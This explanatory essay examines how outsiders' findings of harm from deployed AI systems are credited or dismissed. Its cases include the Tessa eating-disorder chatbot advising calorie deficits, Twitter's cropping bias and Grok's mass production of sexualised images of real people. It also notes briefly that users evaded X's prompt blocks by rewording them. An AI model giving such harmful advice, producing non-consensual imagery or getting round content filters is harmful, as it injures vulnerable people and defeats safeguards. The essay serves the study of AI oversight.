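# How findings about deployed AI harms from outside academia get vetted or dismissed

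## Who finds AI harms outside academia, and what makes a finding credible

Companies, hospitals, police forces and governments use AI systems to answer questions, recognise faces, score people for risk and allocate money and care. When one of these systems hurts someone, the first person to notice is often a user, a reporter, a legal aid lawyer or a programmer working alone, rather than an engineer at the company that made it or a university researcher. An *outside finding* is a claim that a deployed AI system causes harm, made by someone who works neither for its maker nor as an academic. No single body judges these claims. Company staff may look first, then the moderators of a forum or of a preprint server (a site where researchers post papers before peer review), then an editor, a regulator or a court, each by different rules. They sometimes miss true findings and accept false ones.

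### The Tessa chatbot

In spring 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US non-profit, was about to close its helpline and was directing people to a chatbot called Tessa. The helpline staff had recently unionised. Morris (2023) reported in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* that six paid employees and about 200 volunteers had handled calls from nearly 70,000 people the year before.

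On 29 May Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people like her. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Tessa's advice included losing one to two pounds a week, eating no more than 2,000 calories a day and keeping a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. This is ordinary diet advice for most people, but a focus on weight loss feeds an eating disorder. Maxwell described the exchange on Instagram.

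The Daily Dot's *‘This robot causes harm’* (2023) reports that Sarah Chase, NEDA's vice president for communications, commented "this is a flat out lie" under the post. By Maxwell's account, Chase then asked for screenshots, and deleted her comments after Maxwell supplied them. Meanwhile, other people also tried the chatbot. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, told Tessa that she had gained a lot of weight, hated her body and had a therapist who advised against weight loss. When she asked how many calories to cut, Tessa answered 500 to 1,000 a day. It told an employee of a treatment company to cut 500 to 750. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than 24 hours after receiving Maxwell's screenshots.

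Very few outside findings succeed this fast, and Maxwell's had unusual advantages. Anyone could open the chatbot and repeat her test in fifteen minutes, and the harmful output was a few lines of plain English. NEDA's policy already treated dieting advice as harmful to the people it served, so nobody had to argue that it was.

Chase's denial may well have been sincere, since someone who believed that Tessa could only recite approved text had reason to think Maxwell's post was impossible. A university team had designed Tessa to choose among prewritten answers, and Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead that team, told Michigan Public that by design the chatbot "couldn't go off the rails." But before Maxwell's post, Cass, the company that ran Tessa, had added a feature that generated new answers. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive,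 Liz Thompson, said nobody had told NEDA about it.

NEDA had been warned as early as October 2022, when Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorder organisation, sent it screenshots in which Tessa steered her away from "unhealthy" snacks. The wording soon disappeared. Rauws said that this text was prewritten, but that in early 2023 NEDA flagged a second answer, which came from the generative feature, and Cass dealt with it right away. Thompson said she did not know which episode he meant. After Maxwell's post, she told the news site Insider that NEDA had not seen messages of this kind before, in a statement preserved by the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. If Rauws is right, both organisations knew of a problem in the component that failed in May, but they corrected one answer and left the component running.

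### Four kinds of finder

Users like Maxwell encounter a system in the situations where it does harm. There are many of them, but each sees only their own interactions with it, and they rarely have credentials that a company would recognise. Some users pool their tests, a practice researchers call everyday auditing. People who are subject to a system without using it, such as a benefits claimant or a passer-by on a police camera, are in a weaker position because they may not know that an algorithm is involved.

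Journalists can reach the public and get officials to respond. Two weeks after the Associated Press published a story on tools that screen reports of child neglect, Oregon's Department of Human Services dropped the one it used. But reporters usually can't see inside the systems they report on and don't have the statistical staff to make up for that.

Campaign groups often know the affected people personally, which can make up for a lack of data. In Missouri, legal aid organisations and home care nurses filled in assessments for 1,200 patients to work out how a proposed care-allocation formula would affect them. In Spain, a non-profit interviewed women by telephone about the police's risk score for domestic violence after the interior ministry declined requests for an audit. This work is slow and expensive. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000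 on experts to win a settlement over an algorithm that set care budgets.

An unaffiliated researcher may have all the technical skill of an academic but no employer to pay for computing, no university lawyer if a company objects to the testing, and no institution's name on the paper. Access rules can depend on institutional affiliation. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, read the European Union's Digital Services Act as giving outside access only to academic researchers. Reviews of the evidence also favor academic work. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, gathered 62 audits of public-facing algorithms and drew most of the candidates from Scopus, an index of academic publications that would not include a careful test published on a blog.

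Access is a problem for all four kinds of finder. Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in finance, environmental protection, transport, health and other fields, and found that all of them give auditors some way to see confidential information. Outsiders examining AI had none. Insiders have access, but their employers can punish or silence them, as Google did when it dismissed members of its AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Official testing did not fill the gap either. The US agency that benchmarks face recognition software went years without measuring differences between demographic groups, and did so only after an external audit had exposed them.

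### False dismissal and false acceptance

*False dismissal* means rejecting or ignoring a true finding. Chase's first comment was a false dismissal, though it lasted less than a day. *False acceptance* means treating a wrong or unsupported finding as established, as when a newspaper prints a faked screenshot or a company withdraws a useful feature because of a badly run test.

Anyone who screens reports of AI harms has to decide how much evidence to require. True findings probably come with better evidence on average, but the overlap is large. A true finding may arrive as a single cropped image from an anonymous account, and a false one as forty pages with charts. Within that overlap, raising or lowering the requirement excludes or admits true and false findings together.

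Stricter reviewers accept fewer false reports, but they can also reject many more true ones. Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports and 100 are true, a *base rate* (the share of reports that are true) of 10%. Lenient reviewers accept 90 of the true reports and 30% of the false ones, or 270, so three quarters of what they accept is wrong. Strict reviewers accept 50 of the true reports and 2% of the false ones, or 18. About three quarters of what they accept is right, but they reject half of the true reports. If only 1% of the reports were true, even the strict reviewers would accept about 20 false reports for every 5 true ones.

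Reviewers need better evidence to accept more true reports without also accepting more false ones. Chase could have typed Maxwell's question into Tessa before she commented. That check takes minutes with a chatbot, but an outsider may have no way to test a risk score that is shown to caseworkers and not to the public.

False acceptances are also easier to discover than false dismissals, because they usually leave something in public that a later critic can refute. A false dismissal tends to leave no trace unless the finder persists or someone else runs into the same harm. Any collection of known cases, including the evidence that follows, will therefore contain too few false dismissals.

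### Forty campaigns against algorithms

In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) traced 40 campaigns to get an algorithmic system withdrawn, including the one against Tessa. They wanted to know what leads an organisation to "abandonment", which they define as its decision to stop designing, developing or using a system because of actual or potential harm. Academics started some of the campaigns, so not all of them strictly count as findings from outside academia.

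They began with cases they knew from research articles and reading lists, then searched the web for more. They also went through every incident in three public databases up to the end of 2023, asked academics and an anti-surveillance group for further cases, and searched specifically for cases outside the United States and Europe. They picked systems that covered different fields and had enough public documentation for a timeline, and stopped adding cases when new ones yielded no new themes. Sixteen of the 40 cases involved campaigns outside the United States. The systems range from chatbots and face recognition to exam grading, organ allocation and predictive policing.

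The timelines suggested six phases, which can repeat, overlap or be skipped. In *discovery*, critics learn that a system exists or that it does harm. The public in Pittsburgh learned of a predictive policing pilot about twenty months after it started, when the researchers who ran it published a paper. In *diagnosis*, critics gather evidence by testing outputs or requesting records of how officials made their choices. In *dissemination*, they take the criticism to a wider audience, and in *dialogue*, they engage with whoever controls the system, anywhere from an Instagram thread to a courtroom. In the *decision* phase, the owner repairs the system, leaves it unchanged or abandons it, or a court or legislature forces one of these outcomes. The last phase, *death*, covers the aftermath. Most owners who withdrew a system already in use never reopened the decisions it had made. UK exam boards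 were an exception, because after protests in 2020 they rescinded every grade that an algorithm had assigned.

Organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems when the study appeared, most of them by choice. When a court or agency forced the decision, it came much later, often after several years. Consumer products were abandoned faster than tools that agencies use on people who may not know about them, and stand-alone chatbots were among the easiest to drop because nothing else depended on them. Tessa was an easy case in all these respects, as a stand-alone consumer chatbot that its operator chose to drop. The figure of 24 is generous because Johnson and colleagues counted a system as abandoned if even one customer had dropped it. They included the predictive policing company PredPol because Los Angeles ended its contract, although the company changed its name and kept selling to other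 cities.

The study reports that campaigns with high counts of reactions and reposts were "significantly more likely" to get a timely response, and that disputes settled in private were less likely to end in a repair or a withdrawal. Zoom users with darker skin, for example, found that the company's virtual background feature often erased parts of them. Zoom did not respond until one complaint on Twitter went viral, and then it invited the man who had posted it to a call. He came away believing that the company was serious, but the public never learned what it had promised him. The paper gives no counts or statistical tests for either claim, so both are best read as the impressions of people who knew these 40 cases well. Causation is also uncertain, because harms that are worse or easier to show probably attract both more attention and more action.

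Some owners responded to evidence by attacking it or the person who brought it, and in many of those cases they withdrew the denial under public scrutiny. Chase, by this account, wrote that she retracted her statement. When users began testing whether Twitter's image-cropping algorithm favoured white faces, the company instead said at once that it was working on the problem, and it later stopped using the algorithm. This sample cannot show whether a company's first denial is informative, because a correct denial that ended the matter would rarely leave a campaign to study.

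The researchers chose cases by hand and needed good documentation, so every case had already received a fair amount of attention, and 24 out of 40 is not a success rate for outside findings. Nobody knows how many true findings no reporter or database ever picked up. Public sources also show only the reasons organisations gave for their decisions, and money or shareholder pressure may have mattered more. Small details may also be wrong. The study's timeline puts two days between Maxwell's post and Tessa's withdrawal, while press reports from the time put about one.

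Another limit of using abandonment as a measure is that critics can win even when they are wrong. One of the 40 campaigns opposed a New Zealand tool that took ethnicity into account when ordering surgical waiting lists. Its opponents called the tool racial discrimination, and its defenders called it a correction for unequal care.

### Four ideas about credibility

Sociologists and philosophers were studying how outsiders get heard or dismissed long before AI was an issue. Four of their ideas lead to different predictions about what will happen to a finding from outside academia.

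Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, looked at how scientists persuade the public that some people are doing science and others are not. Scientists do *boundary-work* when they attribute selected characteristics to science to draw a social boundary around it, and they choose different characteristics for different rivals. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall described science as empirical when arguing against the clergy and as theoretical when arguing against engineers. Scientists can use the boundary to keep authority in few hands, by labelling competitors "pseudo" or "amateur", or to blame outsiders for bad consequences. If companies behave as these scientists did, they will respond to an outside finding by commenting on who made it, and they will change their standard of proof to suit, dismissing one user's screenshot as an anecdote and a campaign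 group's survey of a thousand people as advocacy. They will also blame contractors, as NEDA blamed Cass (perhaps rightly).

But being excluded is not evidence that someone is right. In the early 1800s, Edinburgh's anatomists shut out George Combe, the leading local advocate of phrenology, which claimed to read character from bumps on the skull. Combe could not get the university's chair of logic or a section at the British Association for the Advancement of Science. He protested that the experts had prejudged him, compared himself to Galileo and urged his audiences to check the facts. Phrenology was nonetheless false. One critic, William Hamilton, tested Combe's claim that the cerebellum is larger in men than in women. When the results contradicted it, Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. How a finder responds to a failed test is much stronger evidence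 than a complaint about gatekeepers, which is weak evidence either way.

Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, argues that an individual listener ought to match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth. *Testimonial injustice* occurs when prejudice leads the listener to give the speaker less credibility than that evidence supports. If this happens, we should expect the same evidence to be received differently depending on who presents it, which a researcher could in principle test by changing only the name attached to it. Fricker does not count an honest mistake about someone's expertise as testimonial injustice, even a careless one, so long as there is nothing ethically bad behind it.

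The distinction makes the Tessa case hard to classify. Maxwell calls herself a fat activist, according to CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice*, and an executive called her a liar before seeing her evidence. No report describes NEDA calling Conason, the psychologist, a liar. Prejudice would produce this pattern, but so would a false belief about how the chatbot worked, because Conason's results backed up a complaint already in circulation. Fricker also describes the opposite mistake, *credibility excess*, in which a speaker is believed more than the evidence warrants. A confident finder with an impressive title can get a false finding accepted this way.

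In the 1970s, families in Woburn, Massachusetts, noticed that an unusual number of local children had leukaemia, and they came to suspect the town's wells. The sociologist Phil Brown used their case to describe *popular epidemiology*, in which laypeople collect health data themselves and recruit scientists to help analyse it. A state investigation confirmed the excess of leukaemia but did not tie it to the water. A later survey by residents and Harvard biostatisticians did find a link, but other scientists attacked it for relying on volunteers. If AI harms follow the same course, affected people will see a pattern first, the first official answer will often be negative, and the finding will gain ground once a credentialed ally joins. Brown also observed that epidemiologists would rather miss a real link than announce a false one, while the families preferred the reverse. Disputes over whether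 a finding is "proven" may therefore be partly about which error is worse.

Steven Epstein, also a sociologist, studied the AIDS activists who changed how US researchers ran drug trials in the late 1980s and early 1990s. They learned the vocabulary of virology and statistics, spoke as representatives of the patients the trials needed, tied ethical arguments to methodological ones, and took sides in scientists' existing disputes about trial design. In time they won seats on the committees that planned the research, but the activists who became experts grew apart from those who had not. On this account, outsiders can build credibility, and a finding will do best when it is stated in the reviewers' own technical terms by people whose cooperation the reviewers need. Maxwell needed none of this, because one reply from Tessa was enough to show the harm. But a higher error rate for one group of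 people does not show up in any single reply, so a finder who wants to demonstrate it has to learn how to measure it.

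## How outsiders notice a harm and measure it

Some outside findings are as easy to show as Maxwell's was. In 2015 the programmer Jacky Alciné saw that Google Photos had labelled his Black friends as gorillas. The app should never do this, so it did not matter how often it happened. Other harms appear only when someone compares many outputs. Latanya Sweeney, a professor of government and technology, searched Google for her own name and saw an advertisement that linked it to an arrest record. One advertisement could be a coincidence, so she searched for many names and found that those associated with Black people brought up more arrest advertisements. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) calls Alciné's kind of evidence instance-based and Sweeney's comparison-based. Many of outsiders' mistakes come from claiming a general pattern after seeing only a few instances.

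### From a chance observation to a tested claim

Shen and colleagues gathered 15 cases of everyday auditing. They began with cases they knew and searched news sites and social media for more, so the collection leans towards audits that became well known. An audit usually starts when someone happens to notice an odd result, often while already thinking about a related problem, and posts it. Others propose explanations and test them, and sometimes the company changes the system.

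Two of the cases Shen and colleagues describe suggest that the size of a campaign is a poor guide to whether its claim is true. From about 2011, small business owners suspected that the review site Yelp was hiding their good reviews after they refused to buy advertising. They compared notes on Yelp's own forums, where some users suggested that the filter might instead be hiding reviews from accounts that looked fake, with no profile picture and few friends. A list of businesses that refused and then lost reviews can't show which explanation is right. If the filter is constantly hiding reviews, some owners will lose a few after a sales call by coincidence, and those are the owners who will complain. To test their claim, the owners needed to compare their businesses with similar ones that had bought advertising or had never received a call. Shen and colleagues write that the dispute produced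 almost 700 lawsuits, though the headline of a news story they cite refers to nearly 700 complaints to the Federal Trade Commission. The legal action failed for lack of evidence.

Guests on Booking.com noticed that when they gave a hotel the lowest mark on every item, the site calculated an overall score of 2.5 out of 10. They tried other combinations and concluded that the score could not go lower, which anyone could check in a few clicks. Booking.com gave them no forum, so they complained inside their hotel reviews. The press took little notice even though the guests had proved their claim, while the Yelp owners got wide coverage without ever proving theirs. Booking.com later lowered its minimum score to 1.

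### Twitter's image cropping

In September 2020, Colin Madland, a PhD student, posted on Twitter that Zoom had trouble with darker skin and had erased a Black colleague from a call. His screenshot showed both men side by side. Twitter's software, which cropped large pictures to fit the preview, cut out the colleague and kept Madland, who is white. Madland suspected that skin colour was the cause. He flipped the image and posted it again to test whether the position of the faces explained the crop, and the preview still showed Madland.

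Other users tried the test. One put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and McConnell appeared in the preview whichever end he was on. Someone pointed out that McConnell wore a red tie and Obama a blue one, so a user swapped the ties, and McConnell still appeared. People then varied the background, the contrast and the number of faces, and tried cartoon characters and dogs. One user proposed darkening McConnell's face and lightening Obama's, which would have tested skin tone more directly than swapping the ties. Another wrote a program to post grids with a Black man's face, a blank square and a white man's face.

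This is good experimental practice, and most of the people who did it had no expertise in the algorithm. But each variation ruled out one explanation for one pair of faces. The important claim was about faces in general, and posting McConnell and Obama a hundred times adds almost no evidence for it. Suppose the software favoured the lighter face in 55 of every 100 pairs. Someone who tried ten different pairs could not reliably distinguish that from chance. They would need about 400 pairs for the five-point excess to equal two standard errors (the standard error is 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of pairs, or 2.5 percentage points for 400). Users also had more reason to post striking results than dull ones, so even a long thread of examples is not a representative sample.

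Most of the people involved did no testing. Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, collected 11,323 tweets about the cropping case from 10,160 people. They labelled 1,800 tweets from this and three other cases by hand, then trained a program to sort the rest. About 69% of the cropping tweets were emotional reactions, 10% offered evidence and 6% offered a hypothesis. Li and colleagues argue that the reactions mattered because they brought in journalists, and through them the company, which is plausible but hard to establish from four high-profile cases.

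An earlier complaint about the same software partly supports their argument. In January 2019 a Twitter user noticed that the preview of a news article had cropped the heads off two women and centred on their chests, while leaving both men's heads in place. Few people joined in, hardly anyone tested other images, and Twitter changed nothing. Shen and colleagues consider several reasons why the complaint about race spread and this one did not, including the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, but leave the question open.

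Twitter apologised within days of Madland's posts and said it had tested the software for bias before using it. That may be true, since a test on one set of images can miss bias that appears in the pictures people post. An engineering lead told users that the software did not use face recognition, but software can favour some faces without any component that detects faces. On 1 October the company explained that the software predicted which part of a picture people would look at first and centred the preview there. It acknowledged that this could treat groups unequally and promised to rely on it less.

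Twitter's researchers later ran the large comparison that users could not. Li and colleagues report that the researchers found unequal effects by both race and gender, so the neglected complaint of 2019 had also been worth investigating. In May 2021 Twitter removed the cropping algorithm and let users post pictures in any standard shape. That summer it published the code and held what it called the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty, a competition modelled on the rewards that software companies offer for finding security flaws. Entrants built on what users had noticed in 2020, though they needed technical skills that most of those users lacked. Twitter's researchers concluded afterwards that professional auditors could not foresee every problem.

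Apple Card users were in a much weaker position to test for bias. In November 2019 the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson wrote that the card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Other couples reported similar gaps. But nobody could resubmit an application with only the sex changed, and couples in which the wife had the higher limit had little reason to post. Li and colleagues classed 85% of the 2,408 tweets in this case as sharing news or information and less than 4% as evidence. New York's financial regulator investigated and, about a year and a half later, found no unlawful discrimination. A writer at TechCrunch called the regulator's methods inadequate, which may be fair, but the users' testimonies could not have settled whether the card discriminated.

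### Where users' searches go astray

These cases became public because they led to something, or at least because many people discussed them. In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) studied how ordinary users search when nobody has yet found anything. They followed 23 people through three phases. First, each participant spent about an hour searching Google Images while thinking aloud. The researchers assigned topics with known or suspected problems, such as a librarian, a "thug" or a wedding, and then asked participants to think of their own. Next, participants kept a diary for two weeks, sending in a screenshot and an explanation whenever they found something that might be harmful. Finally, groups of three to five met in four workshops, where each group picked one of these reports to develop together.

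The participants usually saw the problems that the researchers expected and often saw more. The researchers had chosen weddings partly because the results left out same-sex couples, and several participants pointed out that disabled people were missing too. What participants noticed depended heavily on their own lives. One plus-size participant saw that pictures of groups lacked larger bodies, and later thought of searching for "gamer" after talking with a partner who played video games.

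DeVos and colleagues collected 160 diary reports from 22 people, 74 from everyday use and 86 from deliberate searching. Of these, 126 explained why the behaviour might be harmful, 84 gave some reason to think that an algorithm was involved, and 77 did both. So about half of the reports lacked a basic part of the claim, even before anyone checked whether it was true. These gaps should be judged less harshly because the researchers had asked for uncertain cases and paid $5 for each report, up to $30. A company that invites reports from the public should probably expect a similar mixture of complete and incomplete ones.

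Some participants searched for a term because they expected a bias, and then concluded that the bias was there with little or no evidence. Others drew opposite conclusions from only one or two images. A single picture of someone from a minority convinced some that the results were representative and others that the proportions were wrong. Looking at results for "beautiful woman", one participant thought that every race was present and another saw no variety in skin tone. A few used the results to draw conclusions about the world. One saw mostly women in a set of pictures and decided that the occupation must be mainly female, an inference that a biased search engine would encourage.

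Comparing searches helped participants notice harms. One searched for "good neighborhood", then for "bad neighborhood", and looked at the results side by side. Several tried and failed to find pictures of men nagging, which is better evidence of a stereotype than the original search.

In the workshops, missing context was the main obstacle. One group discussed a report that a search for ear piercings showed only white women, and a member wondered whether the screenshot came from a search or from one jeweller's advertisement. Another group discussed a report that YouTube kept recommending game design videos by and for men, and wanted to know the user's age, gender and search history, and whether personalised advertising was on. They thought of these questions only after a long discussion, when they reached the part of the form about missing information. A reporting form that asks for such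 details at the start would be an easy improvement.

Image search may make users seem better at noticing harms than they are, because it displays dozens of results in a grid where a pattern is easy to see. The examples that DeVos and colleagues chose also steered people towards stereotypes.

### Auditing a classifier with twenty labels

Even a careful user can inspect only a few dozen outputs, but a claim about a whole system may need thousands. In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) built a tool called IndieLabel to close this gap. They tried it on Perspective API, software that scores how toxic a comment is. Publishers such as The New York Times and El País use the scores to flag comments for a moderator or to reject them automatically.

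Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes the procedure. The user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The comments cover the whole range, with extra ones near the line between toxic and acceptable, where people disagree most. In about 30 seconds, the tool trains a model to predict how the user would rate a much larger set. This is possible because Perspective's training data records how individual people rated each comment. The model uses collaborative filtering, as shops do to recommend products, which works because people who agreed with the user on the first 20 comments will probably agree on others. The user then picks a topic, sees a chart of where Perspective differs from the predicted ratings, looks through the comments behind it, and selects some for a report to the developer. An audit of several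 topics takes about half an hour.

Seventeen people without technical training used the tool. Together they found problems that experts had already documented and others that had received little attention. Perspective let through hate expressed without an obvious insult, and it penalised slurs that the targeted groups had reclaimed.

IndieLabel measures Perspective against one person's predicted opinion. When the two disagree, Perspective may be wrong, the prediction may be wrong, or the user may hold an unusual view. Users can catch a bad prediction by reading the underlying comments, but this doesn't resolve real differences of opinion. Several participants objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when a writer used it as an insult, while others thought it had no place in their community. A report from either side would accurately reflect its author's view but wouldn't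 settle what the developer's rule should be. The method also requires data on how individuals rated each item, which an outside group would first have to obtain.

### Community auditors

More recently, *Beyond Bias Detection* (Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) examined whether members of the public can judge systems used by governments. Each of 110 people recruited online assessed up to three of 13 systems, which included tools for allocating public housing and detecting immigration fraud. For each system, participants rated the risk of a mistake and chose from a list the groups it might harm. The researchers themselves had rated each system's severity and listed the vulnerable groups.

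Participants gave higher risk ratings to the systems that the researchers considered more severe, but the relationship was modest. Each additional point of severity was associated with a rating 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. Participants named at least one group on the researchers' list in 81.5% of responses, but on average they found only about 52% of the groups. They usually spotted risks connected with race and national origin, but missed about half of the cases in which gender was relevant and about 70% of those involving parents.

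The 81.5% is the less informative of these figures, because anyone who ticked every box would have scored 100%. The researchers' list is also only their opinion. Before starting, participants watched a video on AI bias and saw a worked example by a fictional social worker, which may have prompted them to look for vulnerable groups. Most importantly, they read short descriptions of the systems rather than testing them. The study is evidence that laypeople can guess fairly well where to look for harm, but it did not test whether they can establish that the harm occurs.

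Other projects start from real use. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study with educators in Hawai'i, responds to a shortage of auditing tools designed for particular communities and the harms they experience. *MonitrLLM* (2026) presents a system that collects a community's real conversations with language models, along with what each person was trying to do and how well they thought it went. Recording successes as well as failures makes it possible to calculate a failure rate, since fifty bad answers would be 50% of 100 but only 0.05% of 100,000.

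### Counting Grok's sexualised images

Denominators caused a great deal of confusion in the winter of 2025–26. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and connected to his social network, X. In late December, users began asking it to alter photographs that other people had posted, mostly of women, to show them in bikinis or less. Grok posted the results publicly, so outsiders could see this was happening without special access. Several groups tried to measure how much of it there was, and their estimates ranged from one image a minute to 190.

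The first count to circulate widely came from Copyleaks, which makes software for detecting AI-generated material. According to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok is generating sexualized images of real women on X*, Copyleaks watched the public photo tab of Grok's account on 31 December and saw roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute, a rate it called conservative. This is a reasonable minimum for what passed through that tab during the review, but weak evidence of the total on X.

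Genevieve Oh, who researches social media and deepfakes, analysed the images that the @Grok account posted to X over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. According to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X*, a reprint of a Bloomberg article, she identified about 6,700 an hour as sexually suggestive or "nudifying". The other five leading websites for such material averaged 79 an hour over the same period. Her figure covers one day, when the controversy was already well under way, so multiplying it by the number of days in the episode would assume that every day was like that one.

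Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that another researcher catalogued almost 500 cases. X's API, the interface through which software requests posts, limited how many the researcher could collect. A catalogue like this can show what people asked for and whom they targeted, but it can't be used to calculate a rate, because its size depends on the API limit rather than on how much Grok produced.

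The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit, used a random sample to estimate how many sexualised images Grok had produced. Its researchers took 20,000 of the about 4.6 million images that Grok's image feature produced between 29 December and 8 January, and classified them with the help of AI. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of the 20,000, or 65%, were sexualised images of adults or children, which scales up to about 3 million. The sample included 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000.

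The larger estimate has very little sampling error. With 20,000 images, the margin on the 65% is about 0.7 percentage points either way, or some 30,000 images out of 3 million. For the images of children, the margin is about 20%, which gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Classification errors could matter more. If the software wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 of the other images as showing children, it would add about 20 false hits to a true count of about 80. That problem is manageable for the children's figure because a person can check 101 images by hand, but checking all 12,995 images behind the 65% would be a much larger job.

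In its own analysis, The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images in nine days and conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The counts are easier to compare as hourly rates.

| Who counted | Images watched | What counted | Period | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyleaks | Grok's public photo tab | Sexualised and non-consensual | Part of 31 December | about 60 |
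| Oh | Images posted by @Grok | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" | 24 hours, 5–6 January | about 6,700 |
| The New York Times | 4.4 million images posted by Grok | Sexualised images of women | Nine days | about 8,300 |
| CCDH | 20,000 sampled from 4.6 million | Sexualised images of women, men or children | 29 December to 8 January | about 11,400 |

Oh's figure is more than 100 times that of Copyleaks, but both can be right. Suppose the photo tab displayed one in 20 of the images Grok posted, Grok worked a third as fast on 31 December as on 5 January, and a reviewer would have called half of the sexualised images non-consensual. Dividing 6,700 by 20, 3 and 2 then gives about 56 an hour, or roughly one a minute. These factors are invented, but Grok's speed probably did change a lot. If the newspaper's nine days fall within CCDH's eleven, Grok made nearly 490,000 images a day during the nine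 and only about 100,000 a day on the other two.

The gap between Oh's and CCDH's figures is smaller and easier to analyse. Oh calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised. If that share applies to the day she studied, the account was posting about 7,900 images an hour in total (6,700 divided by 0.85). CCDH's total works out at about 17,500 an hour, which is 2.2 times as many, but its sexualised share is only about three quarters as high. Its figure for sexualised images is therefore 1.7 times Oh's (11,400 an hour against 6,700). Output may have been lower on Oh's day, or her collection may have missed some posts, but the published figures aren't enough to tell which.

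The shares differ partly because each group had its own rule for what to count. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics, covers 20,000 images that @Grok posted between 25 December and 1 January, collected without filtering for content. It found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people were women. Multiplying the two gives about 43%, close to the newspaper's 41% for women alone. It also found that 2% of the images showed someone who looked under 18, four times CCDH's 0.5%. The two figures are compatible because AI Forensics counted every such image and CCDH counted only the sexualised ones.

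A percentage can also mislead when the sample includes only cases of the harm. *Grok'd*, by investigators at the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), analyses 1,625 requests for abusive images and reports that 72% concerned images of women. Because the investigators left out all other requests, the 72% is the share of abusive requests that targeted women, not an estimate of how often people used Grok abusively.

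Some of the worst errors came later, when people repeated the numbers. The newsletter Indicator wrote that Oh had found about 6,700 images in 24 hours. She had found about 6,700 an hour, or some 160,000 in the day, so the newsletter understated the count by a factor of 24. Another newsletter article, *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, gave the correct hourly rate but wrongly dated it to late December.

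The OECD's database of AI incidents contains a mistake in the other direction. Its entry *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), in a summary labelled as AI-generated, calls all 3 million images non-consensual. CCDH had cautioned that it did not look at the prompts or original photographs and could not determine consent, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Consent was probably rare, since 95% of the posts addressing @Grok in AI Forensics' data were replies to somebody else. But some people do ask for such pictures of themselves, and the sample included images that, as far as anyone checked, did not show a real person's body.

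### X's response

X did not address the counts in its first public replies, and it did not answer Bloomberg's questions about Oh's analysis. Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, which put the responsibility on users and not on the product. A 23-year-old student told Bloomberg that she and her friends had reported altered pictures of her and heard nothing back. When she reported another post by one of the users responsible, X told her that it broke no rules. Grok often generated apologies to people who complained, with promises to remove the images, but these did not commit the company to anything, and in many cases the images stayed up.

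Chan (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* that governments in several countries were protesting by 6 January. Investigations and state lawsuits followed. Copyleaks' *Follow-Up* (2026), published on 6 January, noted that X seemed to be blocking some prompts and that users were getting round the blocks by rewording them. On 9 January X restricted the image feature to paying users, which reduced the number of people who could misuse it but left the capability in place. On 14 January, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*, X announced that Grok on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers.

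Outsiders could check these measures with the same methods they had used to find the problem. AI Forensics repeated its analysis on 13 and 14 January and found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10%. The announcement of 14 January probably does not explain the whole drop, since the earlier restrictions had already taken effect. If fewer people could use the feature, the number of such images probably fell even more steeply than their share.

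Images that Grok had already made were slower to disappear. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still publicly available on X. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that even after X had removed a post, anyone with the image's direct address could still open the image. AI Forensics found that Grok's separate website and app could still produce images far more explicit than those on X. None of the counts of @Grok's public posts had included these images.

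## Reporting a harm to the company

The student who reported altered pictures of herself to X heard nothing back and had no way to find out why. Her report may have gone to the wrong team or sat unread, or a reviewer may have decided the pictures didn't break the rules. An outside finding has to pass several stages inside a company before anyone changes the system, and the person who reported it usually sees only the first and last stages.

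Whoever finds a harm starts by choosing a channel, such as a form, an email address or a button in the app. Someone then checks whether the report is in scope, meaning that the channel handles that kind of problem. In triage, staff decide how urgent the report is and who should deal with it. An engineer tries to reproduce the behaviour, and the company then fixes the system or closes the report.

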